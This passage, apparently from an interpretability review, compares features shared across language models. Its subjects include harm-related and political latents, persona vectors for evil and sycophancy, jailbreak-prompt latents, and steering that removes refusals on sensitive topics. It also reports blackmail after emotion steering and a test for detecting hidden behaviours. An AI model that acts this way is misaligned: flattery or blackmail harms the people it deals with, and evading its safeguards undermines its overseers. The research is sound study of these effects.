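The exclusive latents in Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder are more direct evidence, because they seem to have no counterpart. A random sample of those with the highest exclusivity scores included latents for hiking trails, winter weather, leap years, dowries and settings in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The random sample is more informative here than the paper's best-known examples, which Jiralerspong and Bricken chose from latents Claude had flagged as potentially harmful.

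Some of these subjects overlap with categories where Lan and colleagues found well-matched latents, since leap years belong to the calendar and winter weather to nature. The sampled latents are all narrow, and probably all rare.

The method may be biased towards narrow topics. A topic such as leap years could end up in one of Qwen's reserved latents largely by chance. Because the stitching map works best for common directions, a rare one is then likely to get the highest exclusivity score even if the other model has it too. Together, these two problems could produce a list like this even if both models represented exactly the same topics.

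The models could also differ in a real but minor way in how they represent these topics. Qwen might have a single direction for leap years, while Llama combines directions for years, calendars and exceptions to rules. The latent would then be exclusive in Jiralerspong and Bricken's sense, but would hardly interest an auditor.

Retraining the crosscoder from new seeds and checking where these topics end up would help tell the two explanations apart. Until someone does this, a top exclusivity score is weak evidence by itself, even when the latent's topic sounds important.

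The content of unmatched features is easier to explain when models have learned to do different things, as with DINOv2's geometric latents.

### Differences between layers

In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, latents in Pythia's first three layers correlated most strongly with their best matches in Mamba, and the correlations fell steadily towards the last three layers. The researchers attribute this to greater complexity in later layers, which have fewer single-token latents. The best match for a Pythia latent was usually at about the same relative depth in Mamba, so a latent in layer 4 of 12 would typically match one near layer 8 of 24. Early layers took up slightly more of Mamba, whose first seven layers mostly matched Pythia's first three.

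Lan and colleagues found the highest SVCCA scores in the middle layers. Layers 2 and 3 of Pythia-70m were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160m. The two models' first layers failed the significance test even when compared with each other. At layer 25 of 32, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.3, with 7% of the Llama 3.1 latents left after filtering. Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers contain too little meaningful content to compare, and that late layers may be too specific or complex.

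The two studies differ on early layers because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues measured how well individual latents match, while Lan and colleagues used SVCCA to measure how similarly the matched latents are arranged. Lan and colleagues report that a set of pairs can have an average correlation of 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Their counts of surviving pairs fit Wang and colleagues' result better than their SVCCA scores do. In Pythia-70m, 11–23% of latents in layer 1 survived the filters, depending on which layer of Pythia-160m they were compared with, but only 6–12% survived in layer 5, the last layer. In Gemma-1-2B, 16–28% survived in layers 6 to 12, compared with 8–11% in the last layer. The punctuation filter could account for some of these drops if later layers store more information about earlier words at punctuation marks.

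Dictionaries for a single model tend to be more consistent at later layers. In the T-Tech team's smallest dictionaries, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% at layer 10, and from 4.2% at layer 7 of Gemma-2 2B to 0.5% at layer 18. This may be because early layers are still assembling words from their pieces, so they have more of the spelling latents that tend to be unstable. But in dictionaries four times as large, about 2% of Gemma's latents were unstable at each of the three layers tested, and Pythia-160M had no consistent pattern across dictionary sizes.

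If dictionaries are at least as consistent in late layers as in early ones, dictionary noise can't easily explain why late layers match worse between models. The weaker matches would more likely reflect real differences, at least in how strongly the models respond to complex patterns. No one has yet tested this by measuring both dictionary consistency and matching between models on the same layers with the same type of dictionary.

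### Strength of the evidence

The confidence ratings below take account of how many models and studies support each effect and how directly they measured it.

| Property | Direction of effect | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, between models | Complex latents have weaker matches than single-token latents | Wang and colleagues | Medium: consistent across two comparisons, but only in small models |
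| Interpretability, between models | Latents with very weak matches are mostly uninterpretable, but exclusive crosscoder latents mostly are interpretable | Wang and colleagues; Jiralerspong and Bricken | Medium for separate dictionaries, low for crosscoders |
| Frequency, within one model | Unstable latents are active less often | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | Medium: clear at one layer of GPT-2 |
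| Spelling or meaning, within one model | Latents for spelling patterns reappear less often than those for words and phrases | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | Medium: depends on automatically written descriptions |
| Topic, between models | No clear effect for everyday topics | Lan and colleagues; Jiralerspong and Bricken | Low: no study reports unmatched shares by topic |
| Depth, between models | Individual matches weaken with depth, while similarity of arrangement peaks in the middle layers | Wang and colleagues; Lan and colleagues | Medium: several pairs of models, but different measures |
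| Depth, within one model | Unstable latents become less common with depth | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | Low to medium: varies with the model and dictionary size |

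## Harm, emotion and character: value-relevant features that models share

Value-relevant features fall into three groups. Recognition features respond to something in the text, such as violence, deceit or distress. Trait features make the model's own writing express a character trait, such as flattery or malice. Stance and policy features carry a political position or a rule about what the model will do, such as refusing certain requests. There is some reason to expect models to share recognition and trait features, because any model trained to predict web text encounters violent scenes, liars and flatterers. Stances and policies depend more on each developer's choices. The groups overlap, since steering with a feature that recognises insults may also make a model insulting.

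The evidence on whether models share recognition and trait features appears to conflict. Crosscoder studies find many harm-related latents that seem exclusive to one model, but studies that choose a concept in advance and fit a direction for it in each model usually find the concept in every model they test.

### Harm-related latents in the exclusive partitions

When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama and Qwen, Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 4.9% of the interpretable latents exclusive to Qwen and 8.5% of those exclusive to Llama as related to potentially harmful content. In a second comparison, it flagged 3.4% (185 of 5,376) for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and 5.1% (276 of 5,455) for GPT-OSS-20B.

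| Subject of flagged latents | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 | 29 | 41 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 | 33 | 44 |
| Hacking and cybersecurity | 51 | 35 | 25 | 46 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | 22 | 0 | 7 |
| Psychological manipulation | 7 | 7 | 18 | 9 |
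| Privacy, fraud and other specific harms | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Other harmful content | 30 | 16 | 62 | 92 |
| Total | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |

Violence, sexual content and hacking account for 63% of the flagged Qwen latents and 77% of the flagged Llama ones. Most of the gap between the two models' flagging rates comes from sexual content. Without it, the rates would be 4.0% for Qwen and 5.1% for Llama. The crosscoder may have split sexual content into more latents on Llama's side, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Llama represents the subject in more detail than Qwen.

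The flags are a rough measure of value-relevance. An example in Claude's instructions counts advice to avoid gluten, dairy or sugar as potentially harmful, so Claude probably flagged many mild cases. Claude would not flag latents for positive values, such as gratitude or kindness.

### Twins in the other model's partition

Many of the flagged latents have a twin, meaning a latent for much the same concept in the other model's exclusive partition. Jiralerspong and Bricken give six examples for Llama and Qwen, including these three:

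| Subject | Qwen-exclusive latent | Llama-exclusive latent |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Descriptions of security threats, vulnerabilities and hacking techniques | Instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities and bypassing security systems |
| Manipulation | Descriptions of manipulation by charm or deception | Language used for psychological manipulation and coercion |
| Jailbreaking | Instructions for writing prompts that bypass safety measures | Prompts that try to get round an AI's restrictions |

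They don't count the matching latents, and they may have missed some. For example, they report finding no counterpart in Qwen's exclusive partition for a Llama hate speech latent, but 14 of Qwen's flagged latents concern hate speech or discrimination.

If a flagged latent has a twin, the crosscoder may simply have split a shared concept in two. Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that the models may produce similar behaviour through different mechanisms. That could explain a flagged latent with no twin, since the other model may use several features to do the same thing. It explains twins less well, because in those cases each model has a dedicated latent for the concept.

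Twins could still reflect a real difference between the models if they respond to different text. In the hacking pair, a news report about a data breach might activate Qwen's latent but not Llama's, which responds to instructions. Correlating the activations of each pair would help show whether this happens. Most twins are probably a single shared concept split into two latents, since spare reserved latents tend to fill up with shared concepts, and the same six subjects also produced twins in the comparison of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek.

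### The missing rate for shared latents

These percentages don't show whether harm-related features are especially likely to be exclusive, because Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report what percentage of shared latents Claude flagged. Harm-related latents would be over-represented in all four exclusive partitions if that figure were 2%, but under-represented in all four if it were 10%.

Either rate is plausible. Half of the crosscoders' training text came from people's conversations with chatbots, which probably include many sexual requests and attempts to get around safety training. The shared partition could therefore also have many harm-related latents. It has at least some, including latents for torture and sadism, manipulation, and prompts that try to bypass safety measures.

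The comparison should take little extra work, since Claude produces the flag in the same response as the description. It would be fairer if the shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often, because rare latents are harder to match regardless of subject. Until someone reports the rate for shared latents, it is unclear whether value-relevant features are more or less likely than others to be exclusive.

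### Character traits built from shared latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared latents to transfer character traits from Llama to Qwen. They started with three persona vectors, which are directions that make Llama evil, sycophantic (flattering and too ready to agree) or prone to hallucinating (making up facts). Each vector is the mean difference between responses that show the trait and those that don't, so finding it doesn't require a dictionary.

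To translate a vector $v^A$, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it. They then averaged the same latents' decoder vectors in Qwen, weighting each by its cosine similarity $w_i$ with the original vector:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original and steered Qwen with it.

| Trait | Highest cosine with any latent | Some of the ten latents |
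|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Emotional first-person language from narcissistic characters, sarcasm and exaggeration, personal blogs, offers of help |
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture and sadism, manipulation and exploitation, prompts that bypass safety measures, dramatic monologues |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal or technical writing, corporate and legal language, numbered lists, satirical news |

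The similarities are well above chance, since the closest of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07. But no latent comes close to representing a whole trait. Even a cosine of 0.38 means the latent accounts for only 14% of the vector's squared length. If the ten latents for each trait were perpendicular, together they would account for 73% of the evil vector, 62% of the sycophantic one and 54% of the hallucinating one. The true figures are probably lower, because several of the latents concern similar things.

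The translated vectors still had recognisable effects in the published examples. The sycophantic vector made Qwen flatter the user and agree excessively, much as it did with Llama. With the hallucinating vector, both models made up Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama dark and nihilistic, while its translation made Qwen manipulative and predatory.

A trait can therefore carry over between models without its own latent, because both models have parts that can be combined to produce it. A researcher who searched this crosscoder for a single sycophancy latent could wrongly conclude that neither model represents the trait. Whether a search finds such a latent probably also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries, found individual latents for sycophancy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and used them to change the model's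 behaviour.

Three examples can't show how often traits transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken give no success rates, and they don't compare the translated vectors with Qwen's own persona vectors or with other mixtures of shared latents. These comparisons matter because a mixture of latents for torture, manipulation and sexual coercion might make Qwen sound evil even if Qwen represents malice quite differently. The hallucinating vector consists largely of latents for style, so it may work by making Qwen write like a confident reference work. All three traits are undesirable, so the experiment provides no evidence about honesty or compassion. The translation also left out exclusive latents, so the experiment can't show whether they contribute to a trait.

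### Harmfulness, happiness and fear carried by linear maps

Stitching maps can test value-relevant directions without a crosscoder. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred directions for eleven concepts between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each map on texts about either the direction's concept or an unrelated one. The table averages their results for three concepts over all six combinations of source and target model. A classifier judged whether responses were harmful, and GPT-4o mini rated happiness and fear from 0 to 10.

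| Measure | No steering | Target's own direction | Carried, map fitted on the same concept | Carried, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
| Happiness | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

Maps fitted on the same concept seem to work perfectly, but this may have little to do with what the models share. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, a linear map can usually send the source model's activation on each text exactly to the target model's activation on that text. It then also sends the difference between a happy text and a sad one in the source to the corresponding difference in the target. The happiness direction is a combination of such differences, so the mapped direction is built from the target's own activations. It could steer the target even if the two models represented happiness in unrelated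 ways.

Maps fitted on another concept are a better test. On average, the directions carried over by these maps had 53% of the effect of the target model's own direction for harmfulness, 42% for happiness and only 15% for fear. This suggests that the models share part of the structure behind these concepts, or at least that one linear map can capture part of it. The results varied widely between pairs of models, and for harmfulness the share of harmful responses ranged from 32% to 94%. Huang and colleagues chose the steering strength for these concepts by hand, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

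Huang and colleagues' data don't show whether sycophancy transfers. Even a model's own sycophancy direction raised the probability of a sycophantic answer by at most 2 percentage points, so there was almost no effect to transfer. The persona vector for sycophancy had a visible effect on Llama, so the weak result may be due to how Huang and colleagues built or tested their direction.

### How models arrange emotions

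Researchers can also compare how two models arrange a set of concepts without needing a map between the models. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared 21 emotions in the base and chat versions of six small models. For each model, Jeong averaged the activations on short passages about each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions and calculated the cosine between every pair. If two models arrange the emotions similarly, for example with fear near anxiety and far from pride, their 210 cosines will be correlated even if the underlying directions have nothing in common.

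For the chat versions of five of the models, the rank correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. The highest was between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but it provides little evidence of convergence because the smaller model was derived from the larger one. The correlations between models from different developers are consistent with the high scores for matched emotion latents in the Pythia models.

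The exception was Gemma-3 1B. Its chat version had correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the other five chat models, but its base version had correlations of about 0.2 with every model, including its own chat version. These low correlations may reflect measurement problems rather than unusual emotion features. The base model's activations on unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so they point in nearly the same direction, which makes the small differences between emotions hard to measure. The model was also numerically unstable in its later layers at the precision Jeong used.

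The extraction method can matter more than the model. Jeong also extracted emotion directions while the models were writing about an emotion instead of reading about it. Within a single model, the two methods gave arrangements that correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two different models agreed far more closely when compared using the same method. Researchers who used a different method for each model could easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the models.

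Some of the agreement between models may also come from the wording of the passages. Texts about fear and anxiety tend to contain similar words, so even a simple count of shared words might put the two emotions close together. In an exploratory test, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compared texts that name an emotion with clinical descriptions that only imply it. In the chat version of Llama 8B, texts about the same emotion had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for different emotions. In a 1B Llama model and a 9B Gemma model, the two averages were almost the same. The test used only four short texts per domain, but it suggests that an emotion's representation can depend heavily on wording.

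van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, reduced this problem by using stories in which characters feel an emotion without the text naming it. They extracted directions for 171 emotions from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and found the axis along which the directions varied most. Its correlation with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Anthropic researchers had reported 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where strengthening some emotion directions also led to more blackmail and other misaligned behaviour.

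The models could still arrange emotions quite differently despite these similar scores. If two sets of numbers correlate at 0.76 and 0.83 with the same human ratings, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.27. The pleasantness axis also appeared at different depths. In Gemma, it was strongest in the first 40% of the layers and then faded, whereas in Apertus it was almost absent until halfway through. Someone comparing the models at the same relative depth could therefore find the axis in one and miss it in the other.

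Arousal, meaning how intense or calm an emotion is, was harder to recover. The correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma on stories written by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 in either model on stories written by Apertus. Because changing the stories affected both models, a weak result for arousal probably reflects the test material more than the model. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer with any of their directions, so they can't tell whether the models use them.

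### Moral judgement

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in 14 models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They calculated a direction for each foundation as the mean difference between short scenarios about it and scenarios about other foundations or breaches of mere convention. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

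The models separated the moral foundations in ways that agreed with the human labels. The base models already did this, and later training changed only parts of the pattern. Steering the models with the directions shifted their moral judgements as expected. This is good evidence that models from several developers represent these moral distinctions. But Yu and colleagues compared each model with human judgements and didn't match individual latents between models.

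A direction that researchers can find with labels may not appear in a dictionary trained without them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that in the OLMo models, the directions for the moral foundations have an average cosine similarity of about 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. The foundations are therefore distinct but share something specifically moral. However, clustering the same activations without labels produced groups that hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

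Sparse autoencoders don't use labels either. A researcher could fit a direction that separates care from loyalty in each of two models, even if the models' dictionaries divide moral text in other ways and produce few matching latents. Yu and colleagues did find latents related to particular foundations, but they did so by searching for decoder vectors close to the labelled directions. This difference in the use of labels may explain much of the apparent disagreement between crosscoders and studies that start from a chosen concept.

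### Recognising a value and acting on it

Two models can recognise the same value and still behave differently. Jeong compared the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, whose arrangements of emotions had a correlation of 0.81. When a user repeatedly insisted that a correct answer was wrong, Qwen gave in eight times in ten conversations and Llama twice. Jeong concludes that the difference comes from the parts of the models that use the emotion features, not from the features themselves. That is plausible, but a model's arrangement of emotions may have little to do with whether it gives in, and this is only one pair of models. Huang and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, so their harmfulness direction may weaken refusal as well as represent harm. Researchers need to test whether a feature detects harmful text in both models to show that they share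 a feature for recognising harm, and compare what the models do to show that they share a disposition to cause or avoid it.

Features that predict a model's own behaviour may differ more between models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B risky questions in eight languages. At every layer, they identified the five latents that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one. In all three models, most of the strongest predictors were in the last third of the layers. The signal for harmful answers peaked before the signal for harmless answers in five languages for Llama and six for Qwen, but the order was reversed in five languages for Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the latents' decoder vectors also tended to be similar to those of latents for the prompt's language, but much less so in Gemma.

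Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute these differences to the models, but the dictionaries could also have caused them. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries for Llama and Qwen but downloaded dictionaries trained by Google for Gemma, the model that stands out. The order of the peaks is weak evidence anyway, because Gemma's two peaks were often only one or two layers apart.

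## Political stance, identity and refusal policy: value-relevant features that stayed exclusive

Most of the harm-related latents that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a difference in behaviour, but a few latents for politics, identity and refusal did. Across their comparisons of Llama with Qwen and of GPT-OSS with DeepSeek, Jiralerspong and Bricken found eight exclusive latents with a clear meaning and a clear effect when steered, and all eight had the highest possible exclusivity score. The political latents seemed to have no counterparts in the other model. No exclusive Llama latent promoted the Chinese government's narratives, and no exclusive Qwen latent promoted American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

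### What activates the eight latents

The names of several latents come from their effects, and Claude's descriptions of the text that activates them can be quite different:

| Latent | Model | Text that activates it | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen | Human rights issues in China, dissent, persecution of activists | Answers that defend the Chinese government |
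| Hong Kong | Qwen | Hong Kong's political status and freedoms | Declarations of loyalty to "one country, two systems" |
| Taiwan | Qwen | Taiwan and its relations with China | Claims to represent the Chinese government |
| Chinese lending | Qwen | Worries that Chinese loans trap poor countries in debt | Praise for China's Belt and Road Initiative |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Comparisons between nations, especially involving the United States | Answers that rank the United States above other countries |
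| CCP alignment | DeepSeek | Chinese politics and sensitive topics about China | Answers that defend the Chinese government |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | AI responses that decline to reproduce copyrighted work | Worries about copyright in harmless requests |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | Descriptions of OpenAI as a company or non-profit | Repeated statements about being ChatGPT |

The lending latent shows most clearly the difference between what activates a latent and what the latent does, because it responds to a criticism of China, but strengthening it makes Qwen praise China. It may detect a subject on which Qwen has learned to take a particular position. Llama can almost certainly recognise the same subject, so a search for the latent's counterpart in Llama should look for latents that respond to Chinese lending, whatever their effect on Llama's answers.

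The same applies to the CCP alignment latent in Qwen. Claude's description mentions neither the Communist Party nor its narratives, although Jiralerspong and Bricken add that the latent's strongest examples include government narratives and the language of state media. If Llama had a latent for dissent and persecution in China, someone looking for pro-government narratives could easily overlook it.

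### Steering the political latents

In the steering tests, a strength of 1 adds a latent at the highest activation it reached in the training text. Qwen normally declined to answer questions about 4 June 1989. At a strength of −1.5, it described protests for political reform, the army's suppression of them and civilian casualties, so it has the information and normally withholds it. At +2, it defended the government's actions as keeping the country stable.

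Without steering, Qwen refuses some questions, but its answer on Hong Kong repeated the government's position. With steering at −0.5, the answer also mentioned the 2021 changes to the electoral system and the use of the National Security Law against critics and journalists.

One test of the American exceptionalism latent was to ask Llama which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. It normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Strengthening the latent (+0.5) made Llama name the United States as the leader in economic power, military power, innovation, human rights and culture. Weakening the latent had no interpretable effect.

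Jiralerspong and Bricken then tested the CCP and American exceptionalism latents on 30 prompts each. Claude 4.1 Opus rated every answer from 1 to 5 for political alignment and coherence. In the model that had the latent, strengthening it raised alignment, and the text stayed coherent. Weakening the CCP latent lowered Qwen's alignment with the Chinese government. The same changes had almost no effect in the other model.

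They also checked that the latents weren't for propaganda or national pride in general. With the CCP latent strengthened, Qwen brought up the Communist Party in answers about controversies in other countries. With its own latent strengthened, Llama wrote about the United States when asked to describe Italy. But the published examples for Llama use strengths of 4 to 10, far above anything the latent reaches naturally. At those strengths, almost any latent closely tied to the United States might have the same effect.

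The CCP-alignment scale gives a smooth refusal a 3 and open propaganda a 5, so an average of 3 could come from refusals or from a mixture of propaganda and frank answers. AI judges may also overreport political evasion. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that they reported it two to three times as often as human raters did. Overreporting probably affects the absolute scores more than the trend, since the same judge rated the answers at every strength.

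The results for Qwen are harder to interpret because steering it requires a translated direction. Its score for American exceptionalism stayed at the lowest possible value throughout, which may mean only that the translation failed.

### Copyright and identity in GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, and DeepSeek doesn't. When Jiralerspong and Bricken weakened the copyright latent, GPT-OSS refused less often, but its answers also became much less coherent. At a steering strength of −4, it invented lyrics when asked for lines from a Taylor Swift song. Asked for the opening of a Harry Potter book, it offered to write something in J. K. Rowling's style.

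The latent therefore seems to affect the decision to refuse without improving the model's recall of the text. Some of the fall in refusals could occur because steering disrupts the model, since garbled text is less likely to contain a clear refusal. Steering with unrelated latents that reduce coherence by the same amount would show how much of the fall comes from this disruption.

Strengthening the latent gives better evidence because it stays within the natural range. At +0.8, GPT-OSS considered whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be copyrighted before concluding that it could answer. Strengthening the latent also made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

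The evidence for the identity latent is weaker. GPT-OSS mentioned ChatGPT reliably only at strengths that had already made its text less coherent. In the published examples, at +3 and +4, it kept repeating "You are ChatGPT, a large language model", which looks like the start of a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). The latent may therefore trigger a memorised instruction rather than control how the model represents its own identity.

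Qwen also described itself as a language model trained by OpenAI when Jiralerspong and Bricken steered it with two unrelated latents carried over from Llama. The DeepSeek model comes from the same base model as Qwen, so it may well have some representation of this identity too, though the two models could differ in how readily they use it.

### Which latents reappeared

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained six crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. One was a standard crosscoder, and the other five were dedicated feature crosscoders (DFCs), which reserve a fixed share of their latents for each model. The table lists the topics they found among the exclusive latents in each run:

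| Topic | Standard | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5%, seed 1 | DFC, 5%, seed 2 | DFC, 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
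| Falun Gong, COVID-19 origins (Qwen) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Native Americans, conservative rhetoric (Llama) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| American political discourse (Llama) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

A topic marked "No" in the table may lack its own latent because a broader one covers it. The third 5% run, for example, has no latent for Taiwan alone, but one of its latents responds to a group of sensitive subjects that includes Taiwan's status, Tibet, the Dalai Lama and the Tiananmen Square protests. Broader latents may also explain why the crosscoders with fewer reserved latents found the broad political topics but missed most of the narrow ones.

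The latents in the CCP row also differ between runs. In the first 5% run, the latent responds to dissent and human rights issues in China. The one in the second 5% run responds more generally to authoritarian governments and political oppression, with a focus on communist regimes. The 3% run has a latent for the communist governments of China and North Korea. Treating these as the same latent is a judgement based on their descriptions. Correlating their activations on the same text would show whether they respond to the same things, and steering each one would show whether they all produce pro-government answers.

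Finding the CCP latent in all three crosscoders with the 5% setting leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often it appears. If the true rate were only 37%, it would appear in all three about 5% of the time. The other runs make such a low rate less likely, although they used different settings.

More importantly, the CCP feature's reappearance in Qwen's partition isn't evidence that Llama lacks it, because every DFC forces the latents in that partition to have no decoder vector in Llama. The standard crosscoder is more informative because its division of each latent between the models is learned in training. Its CCP latent ranked only 1,898th in specificity to Qwen, measured by relative decoder norm. The 500 latents most specific to Qwen had an average relative norm of 0.165 for Llama, so the CCP latent's Llama vector must have been at least about a fifth as long as its Qwen vector, which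 means the two models shared the latent to some extent.

### A replication with a shared base model

Jiralerspong and Bricken present the CCP latent in the DeepSeek model as a replication of their result in a separate Chinese model. However, according to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, DeepSeek made this model by training Qwen3 8B Base on reasoning text from its larger model, R1-0528. Alibaba's chat model, Qwen3-8B, comes from the same base, so the two CCP latents aren't independent.

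The DeepSeek model may have inherited its latent from the base model, in which case the second comparison partly rediscovered the same feature. Another possibility is that it learned the latent from R1's text. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1's censorship-like behaviour carries over to models distilled from it. Alibaba's chat training can't be the source, because DeepSeek started from the base model.

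The second comparison used GPT-OSS in place of Llama, so the first result wasn't a peculiarity of Llama. But it provides little evidence about whether Chinese developers' models tend to learn such a feature independently.

Because the two models share a base, their activation spaces should be similar at the same layer. A researcher could therefore compare their CCP latents by taking the cosine between the two decoder vectors, without a stitching map. A high cosine would suggest a common origin in the base model, and Latent Scaling could then check whether the base model already has the direction. A more independent replication would use a Chinese model from another family, such as Zhipu's GLM-4-9B or OpenBMB's MiniCPM4.1-8B.

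### Recognising a sensitive topic and responding to it

Frank tested how nine models from five developers, including both of those models, handle politically sensitive questions about China. The main set had 24 such questions on six topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and 24 matched questions on other subjects. Frank trained linear probes on five of the topics and tested them on the sixth. For the eight models with reported scores, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100%. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, so the ability to recognise these questions isn't limited to Chinese models.

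The held-out topic is essential to this test because, with 48 questions and 4,096 dimensions, a probe can separate the training questions perfectly even if their labels are random. The probes could still have succeeded by detecting contentious text about China, without capturing what the Chinese government considers sensitive. But the CCP latent in Qwen activates on much the same text, so such a probe would probably work on Llama too.

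Frank then changed how four of the models responded by altering their activations along the political direction $\hat{v}$, the mean difference between the two groups of questions:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the political component exactly. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at $\alpha = 2$ and disappeared at $\alpha = 8$, where the component is seven times its original size and points the other way. This is closer to strong negative steering than to ablation, which is Frank's term for it, and the result resembles what happened when Jiralerspong and Bricken weakened the CCP latent. After Frank's intervention, three of the four models gave accurate answers, while the fourth often substituted the wrong historical events.

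Frank concludes that models detect sensitive topics in similar ways but differ in how they route them to a response. Political directions don't transfer from one model to another, but this is weak evidence of different routing, because even a shared concept can have unrelated directions in separately trained models. A comparison within each model is more convincing. In models from three of the developers, the political direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests, with a cosine of about 0.05. In a fourth developer's model, the cosine reached 0.93 in the early layers. The first three developers' models therefore seem to handle political questions separately from harmful requests, while the fourth developer's model seems to handle them almost alike in its early layers.

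The latents in the first table respond to a subject but change a stance, possibly because each combines two features. Suppose Qwen and Llama both have a feature for dissent in China, and later training has given Qwen a second feature that produces an official-sounding answer whenever the first is active. Because the two features are nearly always active together, giving them separate latents would do little to reduce the crosscoder's loss. The crosscoder may instead learn one latent that combines the shared concept with Qwen's particular response, and that latent would look exclusive to Qwen. Testing this would require text that activates the first feature without the second, such as novels about dissidents that don't prompt an official-sounding answer.

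The difference in behaviour can be seen without a crosscoder. Frank screened 46 models with 32 sensitive questions about China and a matched Western parallel for each, such as the Kent State shootings for Tiananmen. Only a few Chinese models treated the Chinese questions differently, and none of the leading Western models did. An earlier screen with eight questions had suggested the effect was widespread, but it wasn't in the larger one.

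A stance can also vary between versions of the same model. In one model family, the refusal rate for sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while ratings of how strongly the answers favoured the government's position rose to their maximum. An auditor who looked only for a refusal feature in the newest version might wrongly conclude that the political restriction was gone.

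### Where the exclusive features come from

Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether these features come from deliberate training or from the data. Comparing a base model with its chat version is the closest available test, because anything new in the chat version must come from later training.

Minder and colleagues found chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B for false information and personal questions, along with several for refusal that respond to different triggers. Chat training can therefore produce separate latents for different kinds of refusal, which fits the discovery of a latent for copyright alone. But a base model probably represents refusal already, because web text contains many examples of people declining requests, and chat training may only connect that concept to new triggers.

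In one unsteered example, GPT-OSS's reasoning before refusing to provide song lyrics included "According to policy, we must refuse". Web text rarely contains this kind of reasoning about an AI developer's policy, so the behaviour associated with the copyright latent very likely comes from OpenAI's later training. The identity latent probably does too, although web text about ChatGPT could have contributed.

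The closest evidence on political stance concerns Qwen2.5, an earlier model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base model to reproduce the chat model's activations on harmless text, then comparing the two on other prompts. If the chat model has no unusual behaviour, the match should carry over. It did for most subjects, but the two models' activations remained far apart on politically sensitive prompts about China. In the same test on Llama 2, activations diverged less on those prompts than on the average harmless prompt.

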